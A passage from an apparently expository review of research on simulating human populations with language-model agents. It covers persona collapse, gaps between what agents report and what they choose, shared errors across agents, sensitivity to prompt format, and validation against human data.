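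The directions for self-reports and choices were also nearly at right angles, so moving along one barely changes the position along the other. Kocielnik and colleagues could therefore combine them. When they pushed both towards risk or both towards caution, self-reports and choices moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report direction, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. Some of these models described themselves as more cautious while taking more risks.

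The experiment shows that self-reports and choices can be separate inside these models, but it may exaggerate how separate they are. Each direction may work best on text like the text it came from, since descriptions of people resemble questionnaires and the other directions were built from game situations. The directions from the models' choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they can hardly represent a general willingness to take risks, and may partly represent a judgment that the cards are good.

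Personas can also have more effect than these results suggest. They did in Okada and colleagues' foraging agents, although those agents ran on a much larger model and their personas were closer to instructions.

### Does a model playing Darwin treat his errors as true?

A persona may change what a model says without changing what it represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with ten historical figures and five invented people typical of past eras. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether and rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so any difference in how the model represents them must come from something other than their truth.

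The researchers trained a probe to distinguish 800 true statements from 800 false ones, then scaled its readings so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. When they gave it a detailed prompt to play a figure, it answered every question about its identity in character, but the probe's readings for the figure's false beliefs barely moved towards true. Claims the figure would have accepted did score slightly higher than those the figure would have rejected.

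Training the model on 300 answers in character also had little effect, raising the score of the false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers had the trained model state one of these beliefs and then told it that many experts disagreed, it stood by the belief in 14% of cases, compared with 65% for true claims that the figure would also have accepted. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, Darwin asserts that the aether exists, but when challenged he stays in character and withdraws the claim because he is "no physicist".

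When a later question depended on the false belief, the trained model reasoned from it only 34.5% of the time. If the nurse wrongly believes a vaccine is dangerous, the model may have her say so when asked but still tell a neighbour to get vaccinated, because it draws on what it represents as true.

A more thorough method had more effect. It trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on the character's descriptions of itself. The score rose by 0.12, and the model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. So a persona can affect more than what a model says, but prompting, the method most simulations use, apparently does little.

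It is less certain what the probe measures. The false beliefs scored 0.43 after training on answers in character, which means they already scored about 0.38 before it. Even before this training, the probe apparently scored the aether well above ordinary falsehoods, perhaps because it sounds plausible or appears often in old books. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something like plausibility. Its scores only weakly predicted which claims the model would defend, with a correlation of 0.21.

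### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations are mostly compatible. A model that hasn't settled on a character will depend on the story to fill in the rest, and the Assistant fits well in a story where someone asks for help. Separate directions could then explain why the model fills in the character differently in a questionnaire and in a game. Sturgeon and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a model can know that the aether doesn't exist without having a settled character.

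Each explanation implies a different way to bring words and choices closer together. Suppose the nurse fills in a questionnaire about risk and then, in a separate conversation, decides whether to lend £500. For each explanation, the table shows a change that would test it.

| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| No settled character | Add the same note about her attitude to risk to both conversations | Answers and choices agree more |
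| Influence of the story | Set the questionnaire and the loan in the same story | Answers and choices agree more |
| Pull towards the Assistant | Use the same model before post-training | Errors no longer lean towards the Assistant |
| Separate directions | Steer with a direction built from descriptions of cautious people | Answers change and choices don't |

The note has to describe the nurse but contain no instructions. "She has never liked being owed money" would work, but "refuse to lend" would be an instruction in both conversations, so their results would match whichever explanation is right.

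The most informative test would combine the note with the shared story. If the nurse's answers and choices then agreed, the gap would mainly have come from what the prompts left open. If they still disagreed in the same direction over many runs, separate routes would be the better explanation, especially if steering could still change one without changing the other.

No published experiment has combined these changes, and the existing evidence comes from different kinds of models. Luo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues included commercial models, but none newer than 2025. The evidence for separate directions comes from four models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the user direction was tested mainly on one with 9 billion. Outside researchers could add the note and the shared story to a current commercial model, but they couldn't steer it.

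## Do many different personas make a varied population?

The residents of a simulated town have to stay in character, and they also have to differ from one another about as much as real residents do. Agents can become alike by talking to each other, as in the conformity experiments, but they can also be alike before they talk. In the experiments below, every agent answers alone, so any lack of variety comes from the model, the personas or both.

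### A thousand personas take a personality test

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured persona collapse with 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, hobbies, criminal record and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. They sampled combinations of attributes and removed impossible people, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual ones. Four general-purpose models and four trained for role play then played every persona. In each role, the model rated 44 statements about its personality from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

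We can picture each respondent as a point whose position depends on all 44 ratings, so respondents who answer alike are close together. The agents and the people then form two clouds of points.

Coverage is the share of the human cloud that the agents reach. Around each person, the researchers drew a neighbourhood just large enough to contain a fixed number of other people:

coverage = neighbourhoods with at least one agent / all neighbourhoods

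If the agents reach the neighbourhoods of 1,029 of the 2,058 people, coverage is 0.5.

Agents could reach many neighbourhoods and still gather in a few dense clusters. The Hopkins statistic measures this:

H = A / (A + B)

A is the total distance from a set of random points to their nearest agents, and B is the total distance from the same number of sampled agents to their nearest other agents. If the agents are clustered, B is small compared with A. With A = 30 and B = 10, H is 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75. Agents scattered at random give an H of about 0.5, and tightly clustered agents give nearly 1.

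Local dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which similar respondents differ. On a line, doubling the distance from a point takes in twice as many neighbours, and on a flat surface it takes in four times as many. In general,

neighbours within 2r / neighbours within r ≈ 2ᵈ

where d is the local dimension. This catches a failure that coverage misses. In the researchers' illustration, points along a single curve reach 89% of the human neighbourhoods, although they differ in only one way.

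The last measure is the effective number of answers to a statement:

E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²)

Here p₁ is the share of respondents who chose 1, and so on. If all five ratings are equally common, E is 5. If 90% of the agents choose 3 and 10% choose 4, E is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.22, so the population is only slightly more varied than one in which every agent chooses 3.

| | Coverage | Clustering (H) | Local dimension | Effective answers |
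|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 |
| HER-32B (role play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

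Seven of the eight models clustered more than people did and had at most about half the human dimension. In the most extreme case, CoSER-Llama-8B used only the ratings 1, 3 and 5, and 83.7% of its answers were a neutral 3.

MiniMax-M2-Her shows why a researcher needs several measures. Its agents' answers varied along more dimensions than people's and used more of the scale, but they were almost never close to a real person's answers. Agents that answered mostly at random would produce much the same results. When the model wrote three self-introductions for each persona, 83% of the variation in language was between introductions for the same persona, which also suggests that most of the model's variety was noise.

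### How much of this comes from the design?

Human coverage is 1.00 by construction, because each neighbourhood reaches other members of the same sample. A fresh sample of Americans would score somewhat lower. The personas also came from many countries and did not otherwise match the American participants. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their test lenient, since a worldwide sample of people would be harder to cover. But an agent may also fall outside the human neighbourhoods because it is playing someone unlike the people in the American sample.

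The assigned traits are a bigger complication. Each of the 44 statements belongs to one of the Big Five. If a model rated every statement using only the assigned level of its trait, the 1,144 agents could produce at most 3⁵ = 243 different sets of ratings. The ratings would look clustered and low-dimensional even though every agent had followed its instructions. The human participants had no assigned levels, so nothing pushed them into such groups.

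This doesn't make the agents realistic. Two people who are both very extraverted can still differ in how talkative or assertive they are. The agents seem to lack the variation found among people who fit the same description, and a longer list of attributes doesn't necessarily add it.

Increasing the number of agents from 50 to 1,100 didn't make the population much more varied either. Coverage and dimension rose little, and clustering got worse.

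Training for role play had mixed effects. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, the same model after further training on literary characters. In a second series, coverage fell from 0.64 for Qwen3-32B to 0.56 after similar training and to 0.38 for HER-32B, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the middle model to approximate a stage of HER-32B's development, so the last step is not an exact comparison. On the other three measures, HER-32B was somewhat closer to people than Qwen3-32B was. Its agents were more varied, but they came near fewer of the real people. Two series can't show what such training does in general.

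Collapse also depends on the task. On 131 moral dilemmas, again rated from 1 to 5, CoSER-Llama-8B gave the most varied answers. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on the personality test, gave the same rating for every persona on 17 of the dilemmas. There were no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear which model's answers were closer to people's.

Visible attributes appeared most often in the self-introductions. Averaged over the models, 89% mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. These figures come from a keyword search, which would miss someone who conveyed her class by describing her street. HER-32B declined to play one persona, partly on the grounds that high neuroticism and low agreeableness were a poor fit for an accountant. A population simulated with this model might therefore lack accountants with those traits.

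### Does following the persona reduce variety?

Xiao and colleagues report a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. They measured fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned level of a trait and the agent's score on it. They then measured how far apart the high and low groups were:

d = (average of high group − average of low group) / standard deviation within the groups

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap of more than six standard deviations, and for Qwen3-32B the gap was 13.7. The researchers compare these gaps with gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people.

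The human figures, however, describe groups such as men and women, which overlap heavily on every trait and were not formed by picking people who were high or low on it. If a researcher did pick people that way, using questionnaire scores that follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4.1 standard deviations, because sorting pulls the averages apart and shrinks the spread within each group. The top and bottom tenths would differ by about 8.5. A gap of six or seven is therefore not obviously exaggerated for agents told to be high or low. The gaps of 9.6, 11.0 and 13.7 for the three most polarized models are harder to explain this way.

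The link between fidelity and large gaps is also partly arithmetic. With three bell-shaped groups of equal size, the rank correlation can't exceed 0.9 unless the high and low groups are nearly five standard deviations apart. Any model that scored above 0.9 was therefore almost bound to look polarized.

The most faithful models did not have the lowest coverage, which is evidence against a trade-off between fidelity and variety. Qwen3-32B had the highest fidelity (0.94) and the second-highest coverage, and MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest of both. But the experiment does suggest that a model can get a very high fidelity score without producing variety, by making every cautious character extremely cautious in the same way.

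### Personas copied from real people

A fairer test is to give agents the traits of actual people and compare each agent with the person it is based on. Suchecki and Florès (2026) did this in *Answering the persona, not the person*, using 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 of a respondent's own answers, 21 of them about personal values. Playing these personas, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 other questions from the survey, on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change.

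The researchers used a regression to predict answers from personas, and divided the variation in answers into a part the persona accounts for and a part it doesn't. In the table, 1 equals the total variation in people's answers to the same questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
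| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Personas influenced the agents 2.4 to 3.2 times as much as the same facts influenced people, and the agents lacked most of the variation among people that those facts don't explain. For example, two retired nurses who are the same age, live in the same country and report the same health, income and values may well disagree about immigration, but two agents with their personas would probably give nearly the same answer.

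This supports the idea of exaggerated differences and avoids the problem of assigned trait levels. It also shows that collapse doesn't always mean too little spread. On whether children should learn obedience, differences between personas alone made the agents' answers vary more than people's did. On interest in politics, by contrast, 80% of Gemini's agents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested", compared with 33% of people. A fifth of the people said they were not at all interested, but almost no agents did.

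The models relied most on the attribute closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini's agents rated their personal responsibility for reducing climate change, concern for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation. For people it accounted for 25%, and their country mattered more. The agents' answers to the 15 questions also varied in only about five independent ways, compared with nearly ten for people. The agents' local dimension, a different measure, was also about half the human figure.

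Asking the same questions again recovers little of the missing variation. When the researchers asked 1,000 of the GPT-5-mini agents the same questions three times, the differences between repeats amounted to only 12% of the variation among people that personas don't explain. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, also raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, but the spread of answers stayed at about half the human level.

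### Is the missing variety only noise?

People don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the variation the agents lack may be randomness that a simulation doesn't need. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) checked this in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using a survey in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. On a typical question, 61% of the variation between people was stable and 39% was noise. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, like a taste for jazz or a dislike of coriander, which is hard to predict from a general description of a person. The language model recovered about a tenth of it.

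Ahn and colleagues also show that a population can have a realistic spread of answers even when individual personas are wrong. If the nurse and a professional gambler swapped answers, the population would be just as varied, but both would answer out of character. Similarly, when other researchers trained GPT-4.1 on people's survey answers, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the predictions matched the individual people less well.

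*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measures how well simulated survey respondents cover the combinations of answers that real people give. No model reached the human level, and in the main tests all of them did worse than a method that draws each answer separately from the human totals, ignoring any connection between answers. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models' answers about well-being varied too little overall but largely preserved the pattern of which socioeconomic groups vary more than others.

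### Do richer personas help?

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that telling the model more about each person, an obvious way to add variety, can make personas more alike. They began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. For each persona, they averaged the model's internal activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions, then measured the average distance between personas.

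| Model | Age and gender | All five attributes | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, before post-training | 9.1 | 6.0 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, after post-training | 14.4 | 5.9 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, before post-training | 8.2 | 5.8 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, after post-training | 14.2 | 6.4 | 55% |

Longer prompts don't seem to cause the decline. When the researchers expanded the description from 12 to about 2,000 tokens without changing the attributes, the distances went up and down without a clear trend. The researchers suggest that the attributes interfere with one another inside the model. In the post-trained models, most of the decline came with the first addition, education, so the table is weaker evidence about what happens as a persona grows from five attributes to fifty. A caption in the paper also gives different distances for the richer Qwen personas, though these still decline.

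The models ended up with almost the same distances between personas with or without post-training. The post-trained models had a larger percentage decline because they had put the simple personas further apart to begin with. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude from the larger decline that post-training makes the collapse worse. It may instead exaggerate the difference between, say, a young man and an old woman when the model is told nothing else about them.

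The researchers also compared behaviour, which distances between activations do not measure. They took groups of people who disagreed strongly in surveys and compared them with agents playing those groups. Larger disagreements between people did not reliably go with larger differences between agents, with correlations ranging from −0.37 to 0.30. However, selecting only groups that disagree strongly weakens any correlation, because the size of the disagreement then varies less.

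In a more practical test, agents described only by age and gender were 70% accurate at predicting which marketing emails would do well, compared with 59% for agents based on detailed customer profiles. The profiles differed in content as well as length, and agents can do well on this task by making good predictions on average, without being a varied population.

Ahn and colleagues got a different result when they compared each agent with the person it represented. With no persona, GPT-4.1 accounted for 0.1% of the differences between people on the same question. Demographic facts raised this to 2.2%, and a full record of earlier surveys raised it to 4.4%. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. A simple regression on the same records reached 9.0%, although it also learned from other people's answers to the question. More detail about a person can therefore help, but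 even the full record left over 95% of the differences unexplained.

### Asking for the whole distribution

If separate agents can't produce a realistic spread of answers, a researcher can ask the model for the spread directly. Özkan compared the two approaches using data from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In the first, 40 characters based on these respondents each chose one of several reactions to a situation, and Özkan pooled their choices. In the second, Özkan used one prompt to ask the model what share of the population would choose each option, and averaged three replies.

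In the pooled choices, the most popular option received 69% of the votes on average, compared with 36% when the model estimated the whole distribution. Özkan counted a run as collapsed if the top option's share of the agents' votes was more than 15 percentage points above the model's own estimate, which happened in 17 of 20 runs. The agents converged most when one option was clearly the sensible one, but they also did so on matters of taste. On a question about food, 96% of them made the same choice.

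The 85% figure comes from comparing the choices of the model's agents with the same model's estimate of how the population would choose. The mismatch resembles that of the inconsistent players in the Trust Game, but it doesn't show whether the agents or the estimate is closer to the truth. If 70% of Turks would in fact choose the sensible option, the agents would be right and the estimate would be too varied.

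Özkan compared both methods with a real election. The characters' votes, predicted from their values, gave the largest party 88.0%, when its true share was 42.6%. The direct estimate was much closer. Moving only 5.1% of its votes to other parties would make it match the official result, compared with 9.5% for the survey respondents' own reports of how they had voted. But the election took place before the model's training ended, so Özkan concludes that the model had memorized the result.

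Asking three models for the distribution made their answers 7 to 10 points more accurate on a 100-point scale when compared with survey data. But the spread of their answers rose from about half the human level to between 1.26 and 1.37 times that level. A mathematical correction reduced it to 1.11 times the human level.

The method also depends on what the model already knows about the population, which makes it least reliable for new situations and small groups. In one test, Özkan made a change to the prompt that ought to affect people's opinions, and the average answer moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, less than the 1.49 points it moved after an irrelevant change. A planner who asked how closing a bridge would affect opinion might therefore get a large shift unrelated to the closure.

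The biggest drawback of using a distribution is that it has no individuals. It might show that 30% of retired nurses would lend a neighbour £500, but it contains no nurse who could meet the neighbour, hear his reasons and remember the loan next week. Özkan solves this by assigning the answers to characters afterwards, so that the totals match the distribution and each character's answer suits her profile. This needs only one call to the model for each situation, however many characters there are. But the nurse's answer then comes from a formula, and if she goes on to discuss it with her neighbours, the software has to use the language model to play her again.

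## What can a society simulated with such agents show?

Suppose a town is considering closing its bridge to cars. A planner simulates thirty days in a society of 1,000 residents, including our nurse, to find out whether people would accept the closure. The result might be right even if the agents sometimes fall out of character, because the average may still be correct if the model makes one resident too cautious and another too bold. But many of the errors described in earlier sections push agents in the same direction, and others change how agents affect one another, so they won't simply cancel out.

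### How individual errors reach the whole town

Conformity can produce a false consensus, a risk Taillandier and colleagues call artificial consensus. If 80% of the residents support the closure by the end of the month, the planner may conclude that discussion would win people over. But the agents may have given way to a majority more readily than people would, or they may have converged on the same view through discussion, as Jang and colleagues' debaters did. A run in which agents can't see one another's messages would show how much the discussion contributed, but not whether real residents would respond to it the same way.

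Drift can look like an effect of time. Support for the bridge closure might rise from 40% beforehand to 55% a month later, as if residents had got used to it. If support also rises from 40% to 52% in a run where the bridge stays open, the closure accounts for only 3 of the 15 points. This subtraction is valid only if the agents drift equally in both runs.

The gap between what agents say and what they do can make a simulation seem better tested than it is. The planner might give the agents a survey that real residents have already answered and find that the answers match. But the planner wants to know which roads people will take, and agents' survey answers often fail to predict their actions, so the match would validate only the answers themselves.

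Persona collapse can make the town look too united or too divided. Suppose half the residents drive, and 60% of drivers and 40% of non-drivers oppose the closure. If every agent gives the most common answer in its group, all the drivers oppose the closure and all the non-drivers support it. Total opposition is 50% in both the real and simulated towns, but the simulation exaggerates the divide between drivers and non-drivers. If every agent gives the same lukewarm answer instead, the simulation hides the real disagreement.

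A lack of variety can even reverse a collective outcome. In a hypothetical town of 100 residents, each person will sign a petition once enough others have signed. One will sign first, one needs a single earlier signature, one needs two, and so on up to 99. Each signature brings in another resident until all 100 have signed. The average resident needs 49.5 signatures. If the agents simulating these residents are more alike, with half needing 49 signatures and half needing 50, the average is the same but nobody signs. The example follows the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, which *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites to show that simple individual rules can have unpredictable collective results.

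### Why more agents don't cancel shared errors

Simulating a larger population of agents can average out their mistakes, but only those they make independently.

Let an agent's error be the difference between its answer and the answer of the person it stands for. Suppose that, over all the models and prompts the planner could have chosen, each error has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of n agents is then

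variance = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the agents' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0, and averaging 1,000 agents reduces the variance to 0.001. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is (1 + 99.9)/1,000, or about 0.101. Ten independent agents would give about the same variance.

| Number of agents | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if their correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
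| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.100 |

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, but any positive correlation leaves some error that adding more agents cannot remove. The agents in a simulation usually all run on one model with one style of prompt, so they share any errors that the model or the prompt style introduces.

The planner can't detect the shared error by comparing the agents, because it shifts them all together. If the planner estimated the uncertainty from the differences between the 1,000 agents, the standard error would be about 0.03. The true figure is the square root of 0.101, or about 0.32, so the error bars would be about a tenth as wide as they should be. Rerunning the simulation with new random numbers wouldn't reveal the error either, because the model and the prompt stay the same.

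Using several models would help to the extent that they make different mistakes. If 200 agents ran on each of five models and the models' errors were uncorrelated, the variance would fall to about 0.02. But different models often err in the same direction. In Yang and colleagues' tests, for example, 13 of 14 models described themselves as calmer than they acted.

### One persona in three formats

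The layout of a persona prompt can be a source of shared error. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but over ten rounds two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting.

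Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. The researchers wrote the persona as a plain paragraph, a descriptive bulleted list or a table, trying to keep the meaning the same. They ran each version 30 times on each of four models. In some games the agent played against a fixed program, and in others two agents with the same prompt played each other.

When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The same change of format shifted the cooperation rate by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher using GPT-5.2 would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether self-interested agents learn to cooperate, depending on the format.

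In games against a program that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Cooperating with this program earns 3 points per round and defecting earns 5, so the agents must have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the paragraph.

A follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports similar results in more detail. In GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98.2% with the paragraph to 23.0% with the list. For each part of the prompt, the table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, when agents played each other.

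| What the researchers changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Gemini's 9.0 could be due to chance, and so could every figure in the last row except GPT-5.2's. DeepSeek's 7.7 is larger than the 1 point in the first paper, probably because 7.7 is the gap between the two formats that differed most.

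The list and paragraph formats may not be perfectly equivalent. A list can make the goal of maximizing payoff more prominent, and a model may treat it as a stronger instruction. But simulation studies rarely justify choosing one format over the other, so an effect of this size is still a problem.

Interaction between agents often made the effect larger. In GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against programs and 75 points against another agent. The effect grew by 46 points for Claude Haiku and 29 for Gemini, but shrank by 9 for DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues call the spread of small changes through interaction a butterfly effect. If one agent defects a little more often, its partner may retaliate, and both may stop cooperating.

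The comparison probably overstates how much of this comes from retaliation. When two agents play each other, both have the new format, but when an agent plays a program, only the agent does. Three of the four programs also ignore the agent's moves, so they can't retaliate. Giving the new format to only one of two agents would be a cleaner test.

### Who replies to whom

Ye and colleagues also simulated a small social network to see whether prompts and settings affect how echo chambers form. They gave 100 agents short biographies and fixed opinions about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Over 15 rounds, agents could see recent posts from their network neighbours and then post, repost, reply or do nothing. The researchers measured the share of replies and reposts that stayed within one camp. Because the opinions never changed, the simulation can show who talks to whom but not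 whether people become more extreme.

They first varied how often the initial network connected agents with similar opinions. Among GPT-5.2 agents, a modest increase raised the share of interactions within a camp from 46% to 54%. They interpret this as a shift from mostly cross-group contact to something like an echo chamber. But that interpretation uses 50% as the dividing line, which makes sense only if there are two equal camps, and these agents were for, against or neutral. In all three networks, agents interacted with their own camp more than chance would predict.

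They then varied which agents had the most connections, and the share within a camp ranged from 69% to 76%. Neighbours in these networks were initially about as similar as those in the network that produced 54%, so either another feature of the networks must matter or the researchers measured the share differently.

Their two papers' results also differ on which settings matter, so a single robustness test can be unreliable. In the first paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the second, activity had a significant effect and the number of posts did not. The first paper didn't correct for multiple comparisons, which may explain its result for posts.

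The second paper also compared personas written as prose with personas written as bullet points. Across the two formats, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55.1% of the time. With prose, they contacted the other camps more often and formed a less segregated network. Checking only whether agents still posted and replied at the usual rates would not have revealed these differences.

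### What an audit can and can't detect

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a simulation before drawing conclusions from it. They would first state the claim, list the choices that could affect it, and decide which alternatives to try and what result would still support the claim. After running the alternatives, they would report how much the outcome changed and how far the claim still holds.

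The audit separates choices that are part of the social question from those that are not. If an echo chamber forms only in networks where similar people are already connected, the claim holds for those networks, and the researcher should say so. If cooperation depends on bullet points, the result is an artefact, because bullet points have no counterpart in the society being simulated. The possible verdicts are robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation and inconclusive.

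The researchers don't expect anyone to test every choice. They recommend starting with the choices closest to the claimed cause, trying several alternatives for each, and using several families of models before making claims about language models in general. They call for more evidence when a claim is stronger or concerns a subject such as public health.

An audit can find only errors that vary with something the researcher changes, such as the format or the model. If every model makes residents too willing to accept official advice, the result may stay the same in every version and still be wrong. DeepSeek's steadiness in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't show that it plays more like a person than GPT-5.2 does. Ye and colleagues accept this and say that claims about people also need to be checked against human data.

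### When imperfect agents are good enough

Researchers often neglect that human comparison. A systematic review by Larooij and Törnberg, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that studies of these simulations had not adequately addressed validation. Older simulations with hand-written rules had the same weakness, but anyone could read their rules. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make the problem worse because they are harder to interpret, standardize and replicate.

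Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compared their results with human data, but fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people. Most of the studies that checked found too little variation. In one guessing game, for example, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human choices (33, 50 and 66) but rarely picked the less common ones.

When agents vary too little, Wu and colleagues recommend limiting claims to broad patterns in the group, such as whether segregation emerges at all. They don't conclude that every agent has to be realistic. Thomas Schelling showed in 1971, without copying any particular town, that simple rules about when residents move can segregate a neighbourhood. Wu and colleagues cite a simulation with language models that also produced segregation, although its agents were fairly alike.

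This leaves a narrow role for language models in explaining social patterns. If an outcome appears regardless of what the agents are like, a few hand-written rules can usually produce it, and researchers can understand those rules completely. Wu and colleagues point out that mathematics alone can often predict what very similar agents will do. A language model adds most when the outcome depends on what people say and how they differ, but its errors are also hardest to rule out in those cases.

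Some claims don't depend on the agents being human-like. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025) is, as its title indicates, about populations of language models. Researchers doing such a study need to show that the result holds across models and prompts, but they need to compare the models with people only if they also want to explain human conventions.

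### A thousand interviews

Supporters of the method believe researchers can make agents close enough to people for more ambitious uses. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a position paper by Anthis, Liu and colleagues, defines the goal as data that researchers could use as if it came from human subjects. The paper discusses how researchers could develop such simulations and doesn't claim that every current one meets this standard.

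The most detailed evidence for their optimism comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the creator of Smallville. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each person from different kinds of information.

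| Method of predicting answers to the General Social Survey | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Agent with both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The researchers left the questions they were testing out of the agents' information. An agent given both the interview and the survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as people match their own when asked again. An agent given demographic facts closed about 5% of it. Most simulated societies use descriptions closer to those facts, as does our example of the nurse, so we can't assume their agents are as accurate as the interview-based ones.

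An earlier version of the study is better known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is a normalized score, the agents' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. Normalizing the current figures the same way gives 92% for the best agents, but also 75% for always guessing the most common answer.

The extra information also made the population more realistic. The standard deviation of the agents' answers was 70% of the human figure with demographic facts alone and 87% with the interview and surveys. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 in people. Simulated populations may therefore look more politically polarized than the people they represent, even when researchers know a lot about each person.

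More detailed information about people didn't help agents predict what those people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed agents' predictions of people's choices in the economic games were off by an average of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. An interview can help a model predict what our nurse would tell a pollster, but not whether she would lend a neighbour £500.

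The agents also exaggerated the effects of experiments. Agents given demographic facts showed a typical effect 8.2 times as large as in people, and agents given the interview and surveys still showed one 4.9 times as large. Effects that were larger in people tended to be larger in the simulation too (a correlation of 0.92), but five experiments are too few to show that this holds generally. A planner might be able to use such agents to guess which of two leaflets would persuade more residents, but not how many either would persuade.

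Park and colleagues didn't let the agents interact, so their results show how well a simulation can start but not what happens after thirty days of conversation. Several of the researchers founded or own shares in companies that sell such simulations, though the team designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed. They say their findings do not establish that simulated data can or should replace data from people.

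### A simulated vaccination campaign

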